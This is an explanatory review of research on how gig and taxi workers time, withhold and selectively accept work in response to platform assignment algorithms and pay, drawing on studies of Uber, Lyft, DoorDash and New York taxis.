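# How Gig and Crowd Workers Time and Withhold Their Availability in Response to Work-Allocation Algorithms

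## What choices do workers have when an algorithm hands out the work?

Gig platforms are companies that connect customers with workers one task at a time, through an app or a website. Uber and Lyft sell car rides this way, and DoorDash sells deliveries from restaurants and shops. Amazon Mechanical Turk is a marketplace for small online jobs such as tagging images or filling in surveys. On all of these platforms, software hands out the work instead of a shift manager. The procedure a platform uses to decide which worker gets which offer is its assignment rule.

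Platforms set the rules for assigning work, but most cannot require anyone to work. According to DoorDash's *Minnesota Overview* (2023), couriers never have to keep a schedule, go online or accept an offer, and the average courier in the state spends under three hours a week on deliveries. A worker's availability is whether, when, where and for which tasks the platform can assign them work. It includes logging on, accepting offers and stating how much work they can take. Much of it depends on sleep, school runs and other jobs, but some of it is strategic, meaning that workers choose it based on how they expect the platform's assignment or pay rule to respond. Designers of assignment rules often ignore these strategic choices. The clearest example is bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error whom to pick and usually treat each worker as an option that never reacts.

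### How platforms assign work

Ride platforms mostly send requests to nearby drivers. Uber at first matched each rider immediately with the closest free driver. It now waits a few seconds, gathers a batch of riders and drivers, and pairs them to reduce the average wait. In an example from Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*, two riders who would wait 2 and 9 minutes under the old method would each wait 4 minutes under the new one. Location is still the most important factor. DoorDash considers more factors, and its *How do I get matched with offers?* lists the courier's ratings, past deliveries and equipment (such as a pizza bag or bike), and whether another courier is about to finish a delivery close by.

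An algorithm that favors nearby workers gives workers a reason to move closer or to appear closer. Amazon drivers reportedly hung smartphones in trees near delivery stations and Whole Foods shops to look closer than they were (Castro, Ma and colleagues, 2021, *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms*). Uber and Lyft drivers crowded airport terminals to gain the same advantage.

Workers normally receive each job as an offer with a countdown. DoorDash couriers have 50 seconds to respond, according to DoorDash's *How to Accept an Offer*. Uber and Lyft drivers had 15 seconds in 2021. Workers can't hold one offer while they wait to see the next, so they have to compare each one with a guess about what will come next.

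Airports use queues instead. Drivers wait in a marked zone, and the software sends each request to whoever has waited longest. At the airport serving Providence, Rhode Island, drivers can see their position in line, and they can lose it by going offline, driving out of the zone or failing to accept several requests in a row, according to Uber's *T.F. Green Airport*. The queue ended the crowding but gave drivers a reason to turn down short trips. Castro and colleagues calculated from city data that a short trip from Chicago's O'Hare airport paid $10 to $20 on average, while a long one could pay $60. At major US airports, a driver at the head of the line who declines a trip gets another offer within seconds, so the driver loses almost nothing by refusing. The rider, however, has to wait. If each refusal takes about 10 seconds and the first twelve drivers turn down a trip with a modest fare,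 two minutes have passed and the rider may well have cancelled.

On Mechanical Turk and at least six similar sites, clients post tasks to a common list and workers race to claim them, with no dispatcher assigning the work. In *Sometimes It’s Like Putting the Track in Front of the Rushing Train*, Lascău, Brumby and colleagues (2024) describe these workers as "on call", meaning they must watch for tasks without knowing when any will appear. US workers who kept time diaries for the study spent an average of 22% of their daily working time on unpaid waiting and searching.

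Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver parcels in their own cars, can book time in advance. Amazon releases blocks of three to five hours up to a week ahead and shows the pickup location and likely earnings before the driver commits. Most blocks go to whoever claims them first, so drivers mostly compete for shifts rather than single tasks. Amazon also reserves some offers for one driver for a set period. Drivers without a booking can mark themselves online for "instant offers", usually grocery deliveries that start within half an hour.

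On freelance marketplaces, workers apply with an hourly price, and the client picks one of them or nobody. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, studied about 170,000 hourly jobs on a large platform between 2008 and 2010. In an average month, about 16,600 people applied for just over 5,600 jobs, and clients hired 1,100 of the applicants. The average client considered only 18 applicants and tended to read applications in order of arrival, so applying quickly mattered. The same worker bid about 3.6% less as the sixtieth applicant than as one of the first ten. The data are old, but workers whom Stanton and Thomas surveyed in 2023 still considered the number of earlier applicants when setting their price.

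### One delivery offer, from log-on to refusal

A DoorDash courier signals in the app that she is ready to work and chooses whether to earn by the offer or by time. In *Earn by Time* mode, the hourly rate runs only from acceptance to drop-off, so waiting earns nothing in either mode. A courier who picks the hourly rate can decline only one offer an hour.

A DoorDash courier waits for an offer, which shows the pickup and drop-off points, an estimate of the time involved and a guaranteed minimum payment. That minimum includes the customer's tip, though the final total may be higher, according to DoorDash's *Redesigned Accept Modal*. The courier has 50 seconds to accept the offer, decline it or let it expire.

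If a DoorDash courier accepts an offer, she has agreed to complete the order, and the app shows her the route to the store. She may get another offer while she is still driving, again with 50 seconds to respond. If she refuses an offer, she stays online and waits for the next one, but her acceptance rate, the percentage of offers shown to her that she accepts, goes down. An, Garin and Kovak (2025) point out in *Delivering Higher Pay?* that on most delivery apps, couriers who refuse offers also tend to get fewer and less desirable ones later.

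After a drop-off, a courier also has to decide where to wait for the next task. Drop-offs are often in residential streets, while the software gives tasks to couriers near restaurants. She can stay where she is, or drive back towards the restaurants at her own expense to improve her chance of a good offer.

### The choices left to the worker

Across these systems a worker controls five things, though no single platform leaves all five equally open.

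- When to log on and off. Drivers use this freedom heavily. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, followed about 260,000 regular Uber drivers over eight months. A driver who worked a particular three-hour block one week had only a 47% chance of working the same block the next.
- Where to wait. Interviews summarised in *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers* (2024) suggest that experience changes the answer: new drivers preferred to move around and chase high prices, while experienced ones stayed put.
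- Which offers to take.
- Which other app to run. Working on two or more platforms at once, or switching between them, is multihoming. Allon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Multihoming Workers in the Gig Economy*, modelled drivers in New York who decide after each trip whether to stay, switch to a rival or stop for the day. They estimated that about 67% of the drivers on the platform they worked with multihome more often than not.
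- How much capacity to declare. DoorDash couriers can switch on extra types of delivery, and Amazon's *Sign-up and scheduling made easy* advises Flex drivers to widen their stated times and pickup locations if they want more offers.

Declared capacity is the least studied of the five choices, and the evidence comes from simulation rather than observation. In *Sustainable Multi-Agent Crowdsourcing via Physics-Informed Bandits*, Banerjee (2026) simulated a market of 100 contractors. Before each assignment, every contractor states whether it will take a full load or a half load, which adds half as much fatigue. The contractors switch to half loads once their fatigue passes 75% of a burnout level. Above the burnout level, their chance of completing a task successfully falls to a tenth of normal, so declaring less today protects later earnings. Banerjee programmed the contractors to behave this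 way, so the simulation illustrates a motive that real contractors might have but does not measure how many act on it.

### Why log-on records cannot reveal a motive

Suppose two drivers go offline at five o'clock on a Friday. One has to collect a child from nursery. The other expects prices to jump at six if enough drivers are missing, and plans to return then. The platform's records for that hour are identical, although only the second driver is being strategic.

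Economists describe the first driver's situation with the reservation wage, the lowest expected hourly pay at which a worker will be online. It rises for an hour or so around nursery pick-up and falls when an unexpected bill arrives. In the model that Chen and colleagues fitted, a driver works in a given hour if expected pay exceeds the reservation wage for that hour. They found that pay per minute on Uber tended to be higher in the hours when fewer drivers were on the road, with a peak around 2 a.m. on Saturdays and Sundays. The researchers favour the explanation that few people want to drive at that hour, so the few who do earn more. This is simpler than two other explanations that the raw records alone might suggest, that drivers hold back to push up the price or that higher pay puts them off.

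They also note that hours worked change from week to week both because drivers respond to pay and because their reservation wages move, and that hours alone are not enough to separate the two effects. They therefore added expected pay for each city and hour, and estimated each driver's reservation wages from the hours that driver accepted and passed up. This still does not isolate strategy in the sense used here, because the model assumes drivers react to expected pay but cannot influence it. Identifying strategic availability requires further evidence, such as a change in the assignment rule while workers' lives stay the same, a record of the offers they refused, or their own account of why they left.

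Being logged in also doesn't always mean that someone is driving for the app. A driver may leave it on all day while at a landscaping job, hardly expecting a ride. Chen and colleagues therefore counted drivers as working in a given hour only if they spent at least ten minutes of it carrying a passenger or driving to one.

Labour supply elasticity is the standard measure of how workers respond to pay. It is the percentage change in work supplied when pay rises by 1%, whatever the workers' reasons. If a 10% rise in pay brings 5% more hours, the elasticity is 0.5.

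### What an hour online is worth

One identity ties these choices to income:

hourly earnings = pay per task × tasks completed per online hour

A courier who averages $8 a task and completes two an hour earns $16 an hour, before fuel and other costs. If each task takes 20 minutes, she is busy for 40 minutes of the hour, so her utilisation (the share of online time spent on paid tasks) is two thirds.

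Hourly earnings are pay per task multiplied by tasks per hour, and either can change. Under oversupply, when more workers are online than the current flow of tasks can keep busy, workers wait longer between tasks. At one and a half tasks an hour, the courier earns $12 an hour, although pay per task is unchanged. Surge pricing changes pay per task. It is an automatic price rise when demand in an area exceeds the supply of online workers, and Uber has shown it to drivers both as a multiplier (such as 1.6 times the standard fare) and as a flat sum added to each trip. A surge that attracts many drivers raises pay per task, but each driver gets fewer tasks as more drivers arrive.

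Refusing an offer trades one term for the other. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, write a driver's hourly earnings as

*R* = *W* / (1/(*λF*) + *L*)

where *W* is the average pay of the trips the driver accepts, *L* is their average length in hours, *λ* is the number of offers that arrive per hour of waiting, and *F* is the share of them the driver accepts. The term 1/(*λF*) is the average wait for an acceptable offer. Being choosier raises *W*, but it lowers *F* and so lengthens the wait.

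Suppose the courier earning $16 an hour accepts every offer, and half pay $4 and half pay $12. She waits 10 minutes on average for an offer and each task takes 20 minutes, so she completes two tasks an hour. If she refuses every $4 offer, her average wait doubles to 20 minutes and she completes one and a half tasks an hour. Each now pays $12, so she earns $18 an hour, $2 more than before.

If only the pay changes, so that half the offers are worth $7 and half $9, the average is still $8 and accepting everything still brings $16. If she holds out for the $9 orders, she completes one and a half tasks and makes $13.50. Long waits can also make holding out worse than accepting everything, even when pay varies widely, as the last row shows.

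| Offers (half of each) | Average wait for an offer | Length of task | Hourly earnings, accepting all | Hourly earnings, refusing the lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 and $12 | 10 min | 20 min | $16.00 | $18.00 |
| $7 and $9 | 10 min | 20 min | $16.00 | $13.50 |
| $4 and $12 | 20 min | 10 min | $16.00 | $14.40 |

A courier should accept an offer if it pays more per hour of work than she averages per hour online. An offer of $4 for 20 minutes is $12 an hour, below her $16 average, so she should refuse it. Seven dollars for 20 minutes is $21 an hour, and $4 for 10 minutes is $24, so she should take both. Garg and Nazerzadeh proved that, when market conditions are steady, a driver's best strategy is always to accept every trip whose pay per unit of time exceeds some threshold.

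Surges complicate the rule because a trip's fare depends on conditions when it begins. A driver who accepts a long trip just before a surge keeps earning ordinary rates while prices rise. A driver who accepts one during a surge keeps the higher rate even if the surge ends halfway through the trip. When the surge multiplies the fare, drivers can therefore gain by refusing long trips in quiet periods and short ones in busy periods.

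The arithmetic assumes that refusing has no effect on later offers and that other workers don't change their behavior. The second assumption fails when many workers make the same calculation. The airport queue has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by deviating alone. Drivers near the front hold out for the $60 trips, and none of them would do better by settling for $15 alone. Castro and colleagues worked out that in a strict first-in, first-out queue whose riders have limited patience, most trips other than the best-paid go unserved, and the long waits reduce the drivers' own total payoff.

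## Do drivers and couriers work more when pay rises?

Hourly pay for time online changes from day to day, and workers who set their own hours can respond to it. In the standard economic model of labour supply, they work more when pay is temporarily high and less when it is low. In the rival account, income targeting, they set a goal for the day, such as $200, and stop when they reach it, so they work fewer hours when pay is high.

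Suppose a courier usually makes $25 an hour, works eight hours and takes home $200. One Saturday a street festival raises her pay to $40 an hour. If she is a target earner, she stops after five hours, when she reaches $200. If she instead shifts her hours towards well-paid times, with a labour supply elasticity of 0.5, she works about ten hours and makes about $405.

When pay varies from day to day, a worker who stops at a daily income target works more hours for the same money. Suppose her target is $200. She works five hours on a Saturday that pays $40 an hour, and ten hours the following Tuesday, when pay drops to $20. She earns $400 in fifteen hours, but could have earned it in ten by working only on the Saturday.

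A platform that raises prices at busy times expects more workers to come online, or those already out to stay longer. If most workers were target earners, some would go home during a surge, just as customers needed them.

### The New York taxi dispute

Economists first debated this question about taxi drivers. A New York driver who doesn't own a cab usually leases one for a 12-hour shift, pays a fixed fee plus fuel, and keeps all the fares. The driver can stop at any time during the shift, which few employees can do.

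Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cab Drivers*, compared the hours drivers worked each day with their average hourly earnings that day. Drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. The researchers concluded that drivers were aiming for a daily income target, and many economists accepted the result.

Henry Farber, a Princeton economist, disagreed. His first reply, *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, examined whether drivers continue or stop for the day after each trip. In the standard model, the money a driver has already made that day should hardly affect this choice, because one good day barely changes lifetime earnings. Hours already worked should matter much more, because drivers get tired. A target earner would instead decide based on the money made that day. Farber found that the standard model described the drivers better and saw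 little evidence of targets.

Crawford and Meng reanalysed Farber's data in 2011 and reached a different conclusion. They allowed each driver two targets, one for income and one for hours, and found that the chance of stopping depended more on whichever target the driver reached second. On a bad day, drivers reach the hours target first and keep working towards the income target. On a good day, they reach the income target first and keep working towards the hours target, so targets of this kind would not make them go home early.

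All of this work used small samples of drivers' handwritten trip sheets. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, revisited the question with the electronic records of every New York taxi from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when hourly earnings were higher, whether or not they could have anticipated the rise. Elasticities varied a lot between drivers, but few were clearly negative.

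The title refers to a popular use of the targeting theory, which held that rain brings more customers, so drivers hit their targets early and leave the streets when people most want a cab. According to a summary by Decision Science News, a blog on decision research, Farber found that hourly earnings were no higher in the rain, and that fewer taxis were out because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

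### Why the taxi estimates differed

The 1997 method compares whole days. Farber considers it a poor fit for the problem, though he used it in 2014 to keep the results comparable. Hourly pay rises and falls during a shift, and a driver deciding whether to stop doesn't know the day's average. Errors in recorded hours also distort the results. Researchers calculate hourly pay by dividing income by recorded hours, so a driver who earned $200 in eight hours but wrote down ten appears to have worked a long day at $20 an hour instead of a normal day at $25. Such errors make hours and hourly pay look negatively related, unless researchers have a measure of pay that doesn't depend on the same driver's recorded hours.

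Farber found that new drivers with low elasticities were more likely to leave the trade, and that those who stayed learned to work longer on good days. A small sample with many novices could therefore contain a larger share of apparent target earners than the trade as a whole.

Income targeting may also be real but limited to small surprises. Farber adapted a model by the economists Kőszegi and Rabin in which a driver's target is simply the income the driver expected to make that day. Falling short of it hurts more than going past it pleases. With *W* for hourly pay, *h* for hours and *T* for the target, the driver's satisfaction is

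(1 + *α*)(*Wh* − *T*) − *θh*^(1+*ν*)/(1 + *ν*) when income is below the target, and

(1 − *α*)(*Wh* − *T*) − *θh*^(1+*ν*)/(1 + *ν*) when it is at or above it.

The last term is the burden of working, scaled by *θ*. *α* measures how much more a dollar matters below the target than above it. When *α* = 0, there is no target effect and the elasticity is 1/*ν*.

If *α* is above zero, the driver behaves like a target earner only when pay falls within a band around its expected level. The band runs from expected pay divided by (1 + *α*)^(1/(1+*ν*)) to expected pay divided by (1 − *α*)^(1/(1+*ν*)). Within it, the driver stops at exactly *T*, so a 1% rise in pay cuts hours by 1%. Above or below the band, the driver works longer hours as pay rises.

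With *α* = 0.2 and *ν* = 2, the band for the courier who expects $25 an hour runs from about $23.50 to $26.90. The table compares her with a courier who has no target and one who always stops at $200.

| Hourly pay that day | Hours with no target | Hours with a strict $200 target | Hours in the mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| $25 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| $26 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
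| $40 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 9.1 |

In the mixed model, the courier stops slightly early when her pay is $1 higher than she expected, but works an extra hour when it is $15 higher. If she had known about the festival in advance, she would have set a higher income target from the start. Only about an eighth of the variation in taxi drivers' pay was unexpected, so income targets could have little effect on total hours.

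Later research supports a weaker form of income targeting. Thakral and Tô (2021) found that New York taxi drivers were more likely to stop when they had earned more, after allowing for hours worked, and that recent earnings had the strongest effect. This is compatible with Farber's result, because a driver may work longer on good days overall and still be a little more likely to go home after an unusually good last hour.

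These studies mostly concern temporary changes in pay. A permanent rise makes drivers better off for years, and they may use some of the gain to work less. Ashenfelter, Doran and Schaller (2010), cited by Farber, studied two lasting fare increases for New York taxis, in 1996 and 2004. They estimated an elasticity of −0.2, so a 10% rise would cut hours by about 2%.

### Income targets and inertia on a ride platform

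Taxi records show what drivers earned, but not what drivers who stayed at home could have earned. Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri (2023), in *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers*, had that information because they worked with a shared-ride company in New York that paid most drivers a guaranteed hourly rate and texted them the next day's rates every evening. The data covered 358 days from October 2016 and included each driver's offer for each part of the day, whether or not the driver worked. About a third of shifts carried a bonus, which averaged roughly half the base rate.

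A smaller share of drivers worked when offered $65 an hour than when offered $45, probably because the company sent its best offers to people who had stopped driving. To correct for this, the researchers predicted each driver's offer from the offers made to drivers of a different vehicle type who had made the same choice, to work or stay at home, in the same earlier shift. Separate teams set the rates for each vehicle type, so the other group's offers should not have directly affected the driver.

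From midday to late night, drivers of both sedans and large SUVs were more likely to start a shift, and worked longer, when pay was higher. Among drivers with the same pay rate and hours already worked, those who had earned more that day were less likely to continue, which the researchers interpret as income targeting. Drivers who had already worked more hours were more likely to continue, which the researchers call inertia.

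Suppose two drivers have each worked four hours by 5 p.m., and one has earned $160 and the other $120. If the company offers both the same evening rate, the driver with $160 is less likely to carry on. Drivers are more likely to continue when the evening rate is higher and less likely when they have already earned more, which helps explain how they can respond to higher pay and still have something like an earnings target.

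Inertia is harder to interpret. Someone who drove all morning may simply have kept the whole day free, which the records can't show. Income so far and hours so far also rise together, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.93, so their effects are difficult to separate. The researchers reached similar conclusions when they used only one of the two measures at a time.

The results differ when the researchers treat each day as a single decision. From Tuesday to Friday, higher offers made drivers more likely to work, but at weekends drivers were less likely to work when offers were higher. Pay had little clear effect on how long they worked over the whole day. The researchers suggest that drivers decide in the morning whether to go out, and decide how long to stay out as the day goes on.

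In simulations, a company that ignored drivers' earnings and hours so far when setting incentives had 10% to 17% fewer drivers than it would have had with the best plan.

### What Uber drivers do with their flexibility

Because reservation wages move from hour to hour, an Uber driver may work on Monday morning for an expected $15 an hour and stay at home on Thursday evening at $25. To value this freedom, Chen and colleagues used their estimates to calculate each driver's gain, the gap between what an hour paid and the least the driver would have accepted for it. The gain was more than twice as large under Uber's arrangement as it would have been under less flexible ones. If drivers had to work fixed schedules at the same pay, they would work less than a third of their current hours.

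A $5 bonus on Thursday evening attracts only the drivers whose reservation wage, the lowest pay they would work for, was just above the old rate. Chen and colleagues' estimates apply to people who had already chosen Uber, and they note that such people probably value flexibility more than most workers do.

### The Boston experiment

Bonuses go to particular drivers at particular times, which makes it hard to separate their effect from the reasons for offering them. *Uber vs. Taxi* (Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, 2017) avoided this problem with a 2016 experiment that offered a week without Uber's commission to 1,600 randomly chosen Boston drivers who had been averaging 5 to 25 hours a week. Uber normally kept 20% or 25% of fares, so the offer raised take-home pay per trip by 25% or 33%. Half the drivers got the offer a week before the rest, so each half could serve as a comparison for the other.

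Drivers had to opt in, and 1,031 did. These drivers were already driving about four hours more that week than those who didn't opt in, so comparing the two groups directly would have exaggerated the effect. The researchers instead compared everyone who got an offer with everyone who had not yet had one, and scaled up the difference to allow for people who ignored the offer.

Participating drivers worked about 35% more hours in their fee-free week and normal hours in the weeks before and after. Nearly all of the increase came from people who would have driven anyway, because the offer barely changed the share of drivers who worked at all.

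The 1,031 drivers were then offered something like a taxi lease. They could pay a fixed sum of $15 to $165 in advance for a week with a lower commission or none, and some could buy a week in which Uber added 12.5% to their fares. Drivers who bought a lease worked about 30% more. The estimated elasticities ranged from about 1.2 in the fee-free weeks to almost 1.8 among lease buyers, so a 10% rise in pay led to about 12% to 18% more hours on Uber.

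An ordinary regression on the same drivers, without the random offers, gave far smaller elasticities. The taxi dispute rested largely on ordinary records of hours and earnings, and the Boston result shows that estimates from such records can be far off.

Weekly hours rose across the whole distribution, and the researchers take this as evidence that few drivers cut their hours because of a target. The evidence is strong for weekly hours but weaker for hours within a single day, because part of the increase came from driving on more days. In a 2007 experiment, Fehr and Goette found that Swiss bicycle messengers worked more in months with higher pay per delivery but worked fewer hours per day. Boston drivers could also have had daily targets, even as their weekly hours rose.

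Drivers were also wary of the leases. A driver who normally paid a 25% commission could halve it for a week for $35. The saving is 12.5% of fares, so the lease pays for itself once weekly fares reach $280:

break-even fares = price of the lease ÷ cut in the commission = $35 ÷ 0.125 = $280

Many drivers who would have come out ahead with a lease refused one. Angrist and colleagues estimated that drivers treated a lease as if it cost about one and a half times its price, so a $35 lease felt like one of about $52, with a break-even point near $420. The researchers' preferred explanation is loss aversion, the same dislike of falling short that income-target models assume. In Boston, loss aversion affected which contract drivers chose but didn't stop them from working longer when their pay went up.

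The experiment involved a small part of a workforce of almost 20,000, so it did not change conditions in the city. If every driver had received the same pay rise, the extra hours would have spread the same riders among more cars, and hourly earnings could have fallen back.

Surge pricing does reach everyone at once, but the evidence on it is less direct. Allon and colleagues' study of multihoming describes research by Miao and others (2022) on a company that introduced surge pricing in two Chinese cities at different times. Higher prices at busy times brought in more drivers, but drivers' daily earnings fell. Part-time drivers increased the number of days they worked relative to full-time drivers.

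### More hours on one app, or more hours in total?

Suppose a driver works 12 hours a week on Uber and 8 on Lyft. Uber raises pay by 10%, and she moves two hours from Lyft to Uber. Her Uber hours rise by about 17% even though she still works 20 hours in total. That gives an elasticity of 1.7, close to the top of the Boston range.

Uber gets two more hours of driving whether drivers work more overall or shift hours from other work, but the difference matters a great deal for finding out whether higher pay makes people work more. Angrist and colleagues warn against treating their figures like the elasticities that other economists estimate from surveys of total hours.

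The researchers checked whether drivers were simply moving hours from Lyft to Uber. Lyft refused cars from before 2004, so drivers with older cars could not have done this, yet they raised their Uber hours about as much as the others did. Much of the extra work in Boston was therefore probably new driving, though the researchers don't consider the test conclusive. The test also can't rule out that drivers took hours from other jobs, such as restaurant work or landscaping.

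None of the main studies observed drivers' total working time:

| Study | Workers | Hours observed | Response to higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and colleagues | New York taxi drivers | Taxi hours per day | Fewer hours |
| Farber | New York taxi drivers | Taxi hours per day | Mostly more hours |
| Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri | Drivers on one New York ride platform | Hours on that platform, by shift and by day | More hours within a shift, less clear over a day |
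| Chen and colleagues | UberX drivers across the US | Uber hours, hour by hour | Drivers work when pay exceeds a changing reservation wage |
| Angrist and colleagues | Boston Uber drivers | Uber hours per week | Elasticity of about 1.2 to 1.8 |

The taxi figures come closest to a full day's work, since a driver who has paid for a 12-hour lease has good reason to spend those hours in the cab. App drivers have no such commitment, and their other income strongly affects how much they work. A study of bank and card records by Farrell and Greig (2016), cited by Chen and colleagues, strongly suggests that people work more on platforms such as Uber and Lyft after their other earnings fall. Hours on an app can therefore rise even when the app's pay hasn't changed.

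### Switching apps and choosing where to start

No platform can see everything its drivers do on a rival app, so researchers must infer switching. The multihoming study by Allon and colleagues used records of 45,208 work sessions by 2,875 drivers at a New York company that paid a guaranteed hourly rate in July 2017. These records showed where and when each session began and ended. City records covered every ride-hailing trip on every platform but did not identify the drivers.

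The researchers used their model of drivers who stay, switch or stop to fill the gap. A simulated driver chooses again every 20 minutes unless carrying a passenger, and the value of each option depends on the chance of a ride, the likely destination and what the driver could earn after that. The researchers then adjusted the simulated drivers' costs and patience until a neural network could no longer distinguish their departures from real ones.

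The drivers in the fitted model are impatient. They value a dollar earned two hours from now at 73 cents, and one earned four hours from now at 54 cents. They will leave for a better fare on another app even if their current app would pay more over the whole day. About 42% switched apps on every day they worked, and 16% never switched. Impatience may not fully explain this discounting, because a driver who doubts that the better pay will arrive, or who might have to go home early, would behave the same way.

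Timing fits the same pattern. Switching peaked in the first hour after a scheduled change in the hourly rate, even though drivers had known the new rates since the previous evening. Drivers often started sessions just before better-paid periods, with clusters at 5 to 6 a.m., before the morning rush, and at 3 to 4 p.m., before the evening rush.

Short-sighted drivers also prefer steady pay. In simulations, drivers on the guaranteed rate worked 7.35 hours a day on the platform. When the researchers switched them to pay per trip with the same average, they worked 5.73 hours, and the platform had to pay 25% to 50% more to get the hours back. The hours fell because drivers paid per trip earn nothing while waiting for one, whereas drivers on the guarantee are still paid.

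Sinchaisri's (2021) dissertation, *Managing The Gig Economy Via Behavioral And Operational Lenses*, contains an earlier version of the model. Its shares of drivers who always switch (41%) and never switch (15%) were similar to those in the later version. However, it estimated a higher average cost of working, $1.34 per 20 minutes against $0.55, and more impatient drivers. The switching shares look fairly stable, but the estimates of cost and impatience depend heavily on how the researchers set up the model and the data.

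The dissertation also describes two groups of drivers who tended to start their day in different places. Drivers with lower costs mostly had smaller cars and tended to start in Harlem or outside Manhattan, while those with higher costs mostly had larger cars and often started in Upper or Lower Manhattan. Both groups worked about the same hours, but the higher-cost group had roughly 4% higher utilisation, and Sinchaisri concludes that its members choose their starting points more strategically. Some of the gap could come from the cars or from where drivers live, since the analysis doesn't compare the same driver at different starting points.

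Drivers in both groups were more likely to switch when they were idle, even though the platform paid them by the hour whether or not they had a passenger. Sinchaisri suggests that a trip for the competitor might take the driver to a busier area, or that drivers might like having passengers.

In *Measuring Strategic Behavior by Gig Economy Workers*, Daniel Chen estimated how willing drivers were to change apps and to change location, and found that both varied widely from driver to driver. An incentive that keeps one driver on an app may have no effect on another.

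Sinchaisri simulated two ways for a platform to keep its drivers. When drivers received their hourly pay only if they stayed active for a full hour, they worked longer and switched to the competitor less. When they had to wait 20 minutes between asking to stop and being allowed to leave, they also worked longer on the platform, but the chance that they would switch to the competitor on the same day rose from nearly 70% to over 80%. Drivers may have switched to avoid getting stuck in a quiet area.

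## What happens when workers refuse the jobs they are assigned?

Drivers who stay logged in still choose which jobs to do. Some decline short trips or orders from slow restaurants and wait for better offers. This is selective acceptance, a form of availability in which the worker is online but accepts only some tasks.

Refusals are common enough to slow the service down. Ride platforms have traditionally offered each request to one driver at a time, so each refusal makes the rider wait for another round of matching. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) models this with four types of driver, based on Lyft's data. In the model, a tenth of drivers accept about one ordinary offer in ten. The rest are split equally into groups that accept about three, six and nine in ten, so the average driver accepts just over half.

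### What workers see before they accept

In 2015, Uber and Lyft drivers saw a passenger's location, name, picture and rating, but not the destination or the fare (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015, *Working with Machines*). For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) studied Uber drivers' forum posts and interviewed seven drivers, one of whom complained of driving 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the remainder, which left the driver with at most $3.20 before fuel.

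Uber later used trip details as a reward. According to Uber, drivers with Gold, Platinum or Diamond status could see a trip's duration and direction in advance only if they accepted at least 85% of requests. Drivers therefore had to accept most requests to get information that would have helped them decide which to refuse. Upfront fares then showed drivers the pay and the pick-up and drop-off points before they accepted, The Markup (2022) reported.

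Most of the pay that couriers see in an offer may come from customer tips. An and colleagues found that tips made up 52% to 62% of combined base pay and tips on the main delivery platforms in Washington State in late 2023, compared with about 12% on ride platforms. Couriers often turn down low-paying orders because the tip is small.

### What a refusal costs later

Platforms rarely forbid workers from refusing jobs, but most track how often they do. In 2015, Uber expected drivers to accept 80% or 90% of requests, and drivers who cancelled unprofitable trips risked losing their accounts. Some drivers could earn a guaranteed hourly rate, but only if they accepted 90% of requests, completed a trip every hour and stayed online for at least 50 minutes of each hour, according to Rosenblat and Stark.

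Platforms now more often penalize refusals by withholding rewards. DoorDash sorts couriers into Silver, Gold and Platinum levels, and higher levels get priority for well-paid orders. Its *Dasher Rewards Program* required couriers to meet a separate minimum for acceptance. The newer scheme in DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating* adds up points from six measures, including acceptance, punctuality and recent orders, so couriers can offset frequent refusals by scoring well on other measures. Couriers can still decline orders, but those with Platinum status can expect the shortest waits.

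A longer wait between offers can cancel the gain from being choosy. Suppose the courier who raised her earnings from $16 to $18 an hour by holding out for $12 orders loses priority for her refusals, and offers now come every 15 minutes instead of every 10. She waits 30 minutes for each $12 order and spends 20 delivering it, so she completes 1.2 deliveries an hour and earns $14.40. She would earn her original $16 if offers came every 12.5 minutes. If they come less often than that, she should take the $4 orders too.

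Few workers can calculate whether refusing a job is worthwhile, because they don't know how large the penalty is. Drivers interviewed for *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) suspected that a low acceptance rate brought worse trips, but struggled to find evidence either way. One had set the app to accept every request automatically. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that six of seven large US gig companies assign jobs and set pay by opaque rules. In *Algorithms of Exploitation*, the same organisation warns that people who decline offers may stop getting work without explanation. These accounts cannot show how often that happens or how much work people lose. But a driver who believes that refusing trips will reduce her future work may accept poor ones even if she is wrong.

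### Refusing without pressing decline

Workers can also avoid a job by making sure they never receive the offer. Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 US cities and read 128 forum posts. Some drivers switched the app off on the way back from a long ride, so no request would take them further away. Others stayed out of bar districts to avoid drunk passengers.

One Lyft driver knew that the longer a driver waited, the wider the area the app searched for passengers. He switched the app off and on at traffic lights to keep that area small and avoid distant pickups. Lyft did not publicise this feature, and drivers who hadn't heard of it blamed distant requests on a fault or on other drivers' better ratings. They either refused these requests, which lowered their acceptance rate, or drove the distance at a loss.

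Drivers who wanted a break during an hourly pay promotion stayed online but parked among other drivers' cars. They collected the guaranteed pay while requests would probably go to someone else.

The interviewees were volunteers, nearly all of them part-time drivers, so the interviews show which tactics exist but not how many drivers use them. They also show that drivers are more selective than their acceptance rates suggest. Logging off before an unwanted request arrives doesn't lower a driver's acceptance rate. A driver who stays online but hides among other cars to avoid requests looks available when she is not.

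Platforms have since built some of this choice into their apps. On DoorDash, some Gold couriers can stop offers from one store for two weeks, and some Platinum couriers can do so for up to three stores. In New York City, stopping these offers does not lower a courier's acceptance rate, according to DoorDash's *New York City Dasher Rewards Program*. Uber's Destination Mode lets drivers look for trips in a chosen direction. Platinum and Diamond drivers can refuse trips in this mode without ending the session, but Uber still counts the refusals. Lyft told Human Rights Watch (2022) that it was testing a filter for trips that start or end within a preferred area, though a driver organiser said the feature didn't work for most drivers.

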